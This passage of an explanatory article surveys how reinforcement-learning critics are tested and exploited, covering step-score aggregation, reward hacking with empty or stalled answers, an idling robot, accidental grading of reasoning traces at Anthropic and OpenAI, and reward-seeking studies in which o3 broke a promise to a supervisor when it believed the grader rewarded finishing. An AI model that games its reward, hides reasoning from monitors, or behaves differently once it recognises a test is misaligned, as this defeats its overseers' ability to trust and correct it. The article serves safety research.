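| Confident | 85% (10 conversations) | 80% (90 conversations) |
| All, as the critic sees them | 44.5% | 75% |

The thought helps both kinds of student, but the critic learns to predict a success rate about 30 percentage points lower when it is included. More data of the same kind would only reinforce this error. The simplest remedy is to give the critic all the information the policy has. Otherwise, the policy can sometimes include or omit the thought at random, so that the fact hidden from the critic no longer determines which students get it. In a simulation, the critic could also be given facts hidden from the policy, such as the student's full problem, which would help it distinguish bad luck from bad tutoring.

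### Testing a critic before relying on it

One useful test is *calibration*, which means that steps with a score of 0.7 should lead to success about 70% of the time. Park and colleagues describe how to measure it. The policy that will use the critic writes new solutions and then continues several times from each step, and the tester compares the scores with the success rates. The expected calibration error sorts the scores into groups and averages the gaps:

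ECE = Σ_b (share of steps in group b) × |average score − success rate|

If half the steps score 0.8 but lead to success 50% of the time, and the other half score 0.2 and lead to success 20% of the time, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A critic that always predicts the overall success rate has a calibration error of zero, even though it can't tell steps apart. The test therefore needs a second measure, such as the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each prediction and what happened. Comparing alternative steps from the same point also helps, because the critic then can't do well just by recognising easy questions.

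Calibration shows whether the critic predicts success, but not whether it recognises bad reasoning. To test this, people need to mark the first error in a sample of the policy's own solutions, including some with correct answers. Accuracy on flawed and sound solutions should be reported separately, because a critic that rarely flags errors can score 95% on the sound ones. People also disagree about the labels, especially on tasks that involve tools and conversations. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), pairs of experts gave the same label to 89.1% of steps, so small differences between critics on such tasks may mean little.

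In the third test, the tester alters a step and checks whether both the score and the result change. In the discounted coat problem, the tester could replace "0.8p = 40" with "p = 0.8 × 40" and have the policy continue many times from each version.

| | Success rate falls | Success rate stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | The critic noticed a harmful mistake | The critic noticed a mistake that the policy repairs or ignores |
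| Score stays the same | The critic missed a harmful mistake | The critic may be predicting success correctly while missing the mistake |

If rewording a correct step without changing its meaning lowers the critic's score but not the success rate, the critic is reacting to the wording. Inserted mistakes should resemble the ones the policy makes, since *Hard2Verify* warns that artificial errors may not represent natural ones. Testing a robot's critic this way usually requires a simulator that can return to the same moment.

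## What happens when a learner is trained to satisfy its critic?

A critic's accuracy on ordinary reasoning doesn't show how well it will work as a reward. Training makes high-scoring steps more common, and a step can score highly either because it is good or because the critic overrates it.

Suppose a step's score is its true advantage plus an unrelated error, and each follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error averages zero across all steps, but the highest-scoring of 100 steps will score about 0.35, and on average half of that will be error. Training repeats this selection thousands of times. It also leads the policy to write text unlike anything the critic learned from, and the critic's errors on such text can be much larger.

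A habit that the critic overrates can take over suddenly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses ideas from population genetics to describe how behaviours spread under GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and has an average advantage of Ā, each batch strengthens it in proportion to π × Ā. For a useless phrase that scores two standard deviations above the alternatives, this product is 0.002 when the phrase appears in 0.1% of attempts. When it appears in half of them, its advantage over the group average has shrunk to 1, but the product is 0.5, so it gains strength 250 times as fast. Such a habit could stay too rare to notice for most of training. The report found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, predicted its later growth better than frequency alone.

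### Adding up step scores

A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step separately, but reinforcement learning also has to count what follows a step, usually by adding up the scores from that step to the end. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that this caused a collapse at training step 25. By training step 80, a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. They replaced the sum with the lowest score, which people also often use when choosing between finished solutions with a PRM.

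The problem about the discounted coat shows the difference. These are the totals before subtracting a baseline:

| Step | Critic's score | Sum from here on | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think about what the discount means" | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| "p = 0.8 × 40 = 32" (wrong) | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| "So the coat cost $32 before the discount" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

When the scores are summed, even the mistake gets a positive total, because the step after it scores well. Another opening thought worth 0.8 would raise the first total from 0.9 to 1.7 without bringing the model closer to the answer. Unlike potential-based bonuses, these scores don't cancel out over the attempt. With the minimum rule, the worst step and everything before it get −0.5, later steps get nothing, and extra opening thoughts don't help.

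In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r by a weight and then add up the results as usual:

weight of step i = e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

At their setting of T = 0.1, the mistake about the coat gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The rule loses some of the critic's detailed credit, because a sound opening thought gets the same blame as the mistake that follows it. This resembles an outcome reward, except that the rule assigns no blame to the steps after the mistake.

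The minimum rule made training much more stable, and the model matched the accuracy of training on outcome rewards in about 30% as many steps. But training on the critic's rewards alone still failed at about step 270, when the critic's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this reward hacking in every experiment that used only the critic's rewards.

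The model hacked the reward in different ways depending on how the scores were combined. With the sum, it learned to keep thinking without solving the problem. With a baseline that penalised extra steps, it put everything into one enormous step. With the minimum rule, it eventually wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The critic reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless first line a high score even if nothing follows. The minimum also favours stopping early, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. For example, one safe sentence that scores 0.98 beats a complete solution whose weakest step scores 0.7.

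Checking final answers didn't prevent every failure. In a run that combined outcome rewards with doubled process rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions. The answer checker accepted them because they still ended in correct answers, and training collapsed within five updates.

### A critic trained without labels

Some critics withstand training better than others. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes a critic that learned from neither human labels nor final answers. A language model with 14 billion parameters read about 13 solutions at a time, each with a proposed position for its first mistake. The probabilities it gave to "correct" and "incorrect" marks showed how plausible those positions were, and the critic learned to pick the most plausible ones. For comparison, the researchers trained a second critic from the same model on the same solutions, using human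 labels. They then trained three policies with each critic and the minimum rule:

| Policy | Critic with human labels | Critic without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model, 7 billion parameters | Hacked within 50 updates | Not hacked in 532 updates |
| Mathematics model, 1.5 billion parameters | Hacked after several hundred updates | Not hacked in 532 updates |
| General model, 7 billion parameters | Hacked after about 30 updates | Hacked after about 100 updates |

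The general model exploited the human-labelled critic by writing empty or nearly empty answers, and the other critic by writing one correct opening step and stopping. For example, when asked for a coefficient of a parabola, it wrote only that it would start by using the two given points, and the critic scored this 0.98.

To find the cause, the researchers trained a third critic with supervised learning, using labels from the unsupervised critic. The policy stopped giving empty answers and instead packed a full solution into a single step. So the type of hacking seems to depend more on the pattern of labels than on the training method. It is still unclear why the human labels are easier to exploit.

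The unsupervised critic averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, while Cheng and colleagues' critic, which was trained on human labels and started from a different model, scored 57.5. The smallest policy averaged 47.3% accuracy on three benchmarks when it was trained with the unsupervised critic, compared with 43.2% when it was trained with outcome rewards. A critic that is less accurate at locating errors can therefore still provide a useful reward.

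### A robot that could earn reward by idling

Rewards for robots have similar loopholes. In *Dejavu*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) left a robot's main policy unchanged and trained a small network to correct its movements. At each step, the system finds a similar moment in its memory of past attempts. It rewards the network if the robot's next camera image resembles the one that followed that moment.

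A robot can earn such a reward by standing still in a familiar place. Suppose idling there gives a similarity of 0.90 per step, while doing the task gives 0.95 but ends the attempt after 40 steps. Finishing earns 38 in total, and idling for 100 steps earns 90. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the reward to

r = similarity + progress + motion − idling penalty − cost per step

with a separate weight on each of the first four terms. Progress is the increase in similarity to the remembered attempt, and motion measures how much the camera image has changed. The idling penalty applies when the scene looks familiar but the robot makes almost no progress, and it is largest when the image hardly changes.

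Removing the idling penalty lowered performance in simulation, as did replacing the whole dense reward with the final result. On four real tasks, the complete system raised average success from 25.8% to 70.2%. The new reward still gives credit for similarity itself, so whether the learner gains by idling depends on the weights. Unlike potential-based shaping, it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

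### What rewards do to written reasoning

People also read reasoning traces to find out why a model acted as it did and whether it intended to do something wrong. A trace that has become "Happy Birthday" is obviously useless for this. It would be more worrying if the trace still looked sensible but no longer described the reasoning behind the action.

Safety researchers predict when this will happen by separating two rewards. A reward on the trace directly shapes its text. A reward on the result shapes the computation that produces the result, whether or not the text describes that computation. The effect on the trace depends on how the two rewards relate:

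| Relation between the rewards | Example with the cup robot | Effect on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | A reward for correctly naming the shelf that has room | Stays informative, and may improve |
| Independent | A reward for writing in capital letters | Stays informative |
| Conflicting | A penalty for mentioning the cup's weight, when the right grip depends on it | Becomes less informative |

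In the conflicting case, the robot scores best if its grip depends on the weight but its text doesn't mention the weight. Experiments with language models on two kinds of task matched these predictions. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, perhaps because language models start with a strong tendency to write down the reasoning they need.

The framework assumes that the trace is informative to begin with and that the model needs it for the task, but neither is guaranteed. On some of the puzzles that Yu and colleagues studied, training on final answers alone produced reasoning that had almost no effect on the answer.

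A critic trained on outcomes rewards the text, but it learns that reward from results. The text reward and the outcome reward are aligned where the critic predicts success accurately, independent where it merely favors a certain style, and in conflict where it undervalues a thought that the policy needs. In the earlier tutoring example, a hidden fact made the helpful thought "go back to basics" look harmful. Training on the critic's scores would discourage the tutor from writing that thought, while training on the students' results would encourage it to keep going back to basics.

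Even an accurate critic will give high scores to thoughts that lead to cheating if the final check it was trained on rewards cheating. This makes cheating more common but puts no pressure on the model to hide it. That pressure arises if developers penalise the trace for mentioning cheating while the final check still rewards it. It is therefore safer to fix the final check first.

### Traces graded by accident

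In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally let reasoning traces (also called chains of thought, or CoT) influence rewards during training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reviews Anthropic's case. A technical error had exposed the traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

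Redwood Research argued that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the earlier error. It estimated that auditing 100 random samples would probably have revealed the larger problem, as long as the auditor knew what to look for. The chance of finding at least one affected sample in 100 is 99.98% if the error affects 8% of samples, but 1% if it affects 0.01%, so rare errors need an automatic test. One such test changes only the trace in a saved attempt and checks whether the reward changes.

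The direct harm was limited because Anthropic didn't rely much on reading traces when it assessed the models' risks. Redwood Research was more concerned that similar mistakes could be much more dangerous with more capable models. It welcomed Anthropic's openness and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake.

OpenAI then found that it hadn't. It built a system to detect this kind of error and scanned its past training runs. In some of them, language models that graded attempts had been able to see the reasoning traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have made the traces much less useful for monitoring, based on several findings:

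- Seeing the trace had no easily measurable effect on the graders' rewards.
- A score for how well people or programs can monitor a model through its trace stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score.
- Further experiments deliberately rewarded certain properties of traces. In all but one, this affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, yet the amounts of training tested did not change the properties OpenAI measured.

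OpenAI shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research, which published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewers mostly agreed with the analysis and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern they would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models.

Redwood Research's main criticism was that OpenAI's measurements could miss a small but important effect. OpenAI had found that graders that saw the trace agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If those two disagree 3% of the time, a 1% effect of seeing the trace could go unnoticed. Redwood Research roughly estimated that training on this scale might involve ten trillion tokens. An effect on 1% of the exposed 1.5% would then cover 1.5 billion tokens,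 which may be more than researchers have used in most experiments on this question.

A change could also be too specific for the monitoring score to detect. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, or about 15 in every million attempts overall, and the graders lowered its score each time. The model might stop mentioning the desire without losing it, while the rest of its reasoning stayed as easy to monitor as before. Redwood Research estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that training had suppressed evidence of this general kind.

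The review also warned of threats to traces besides accidental grading. A new model can inherit uninformative reasoning by training on an older model's output. Rewards on final answers can also affect how a model writes its reasoning, even when the grader has no access to the trace.

### Seeking the grader's approval

So far, the learner has exploited a reward without needing any idea of what a reward is. A capable language model might also work out what its grader will reward and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*, which differs from reward hacking. In an example from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a model seeks reward without hacking it when it could cheat on a programming test but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. A simple program that collects points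 in an unintended way is hacking its reward without seeking it.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that wants to help and one that wants a high score behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing code and the user preferred another, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the *grader gap* as

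(how often the model does f when it believes the grader prefers f) − (how often it does f when it believes the grader prefers the opposite)

In both cases, the documents give the other party the opposite preference. A model that always follows the grader's preference has a gap of 100 percentage points.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. One test asked the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then gave it a task that needed the tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise this often:

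| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding tests, the average grader gap also tended to rise during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against company leaders and involved no grader. Training another model specifically to hack its rewards raised its gap on one coding habit from 33 to 86 points, but a third model's gap changed much less.

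The reasoning traces didn't fully reveal reward-seeking. In tests designed to detect it, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of attempts but reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32%.

These results show that a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes will be rewarded, but not that it values approval for its own sake. It might seek approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both cases in their definition. The graders in these experiments also didn't score individual steps, so it is an open question whether models come to seek the approval of a critic that does.

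The effect may not be universal either. vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3.

Adding more kinds of training task to stop a model learning narrow tricks could also encourage reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader wants. Suppose a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick for scoring well. Each trick helps in 1% of attempts, but working out what the grader wants helps in all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model, in which greater variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's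 *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Keeping rewards tied to results

Retraining the critic on new outcomes is one way to correct its errors as the policy finds them. The best evidence comes from PRIME, whose critic got steadily worse during training when Cui and colleagues stopped updating it. But outcomes don't reveal faulty reasoning that keeps reaching the right answer, so the retrained critic will keep rewarding it.

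Clipping limits how much reward a single error can add. Tsao and colleagues' proof about their robot bonus relies on such a limit. But limiting each step doesn't limit the total. With a cap of 0.2 per step, a policy can still get a reward of 20 by writing 100 overrated steps. The minimum rule limits the total, and its greater stability is indirect evidence that such limits help.

The evidence is divided on whether mixing in true outcomes helps. Cheng and colleagues had a program check the answers to a tenth of their problems, which kept training stable and gave their highest accuracy. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that the same mixture, used with different critics, didn't reliably improve accuracy or delay hacking, and in one case hacking began earlier.

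A small calculation suggests why checking a tenth of the problems might not be enough. The human-labelled critic in those experiments gave empty answers a score of about 0.65. Suppose it gives real solutions 0.3, and 80% of them are correct. If the program checks a tenth of the problems and adds a reward of 1 for each correct answer, real solutions average 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.38, which is still less than empty answers get. Real solutions score higher only if the program checks at least 44% of the problems, or if the reward for a correct answer is larger.

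Developers can also keep some checks out of training, so that at least one measure of the model's behaviour remains independent of the reward. Redwood Research recommends this for reasoning traces, readings of the model's internal activity, and tests that give the model a chance to misbehave. Training against such checks may teach the model to pass them without changing the behaviour they are meant to detect. But keeping a check out of training isn't enough if the model can recognise it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may do well on safety tests because it infers what they reward. They also found models that gave the approved answer after recognising that they were being tested.
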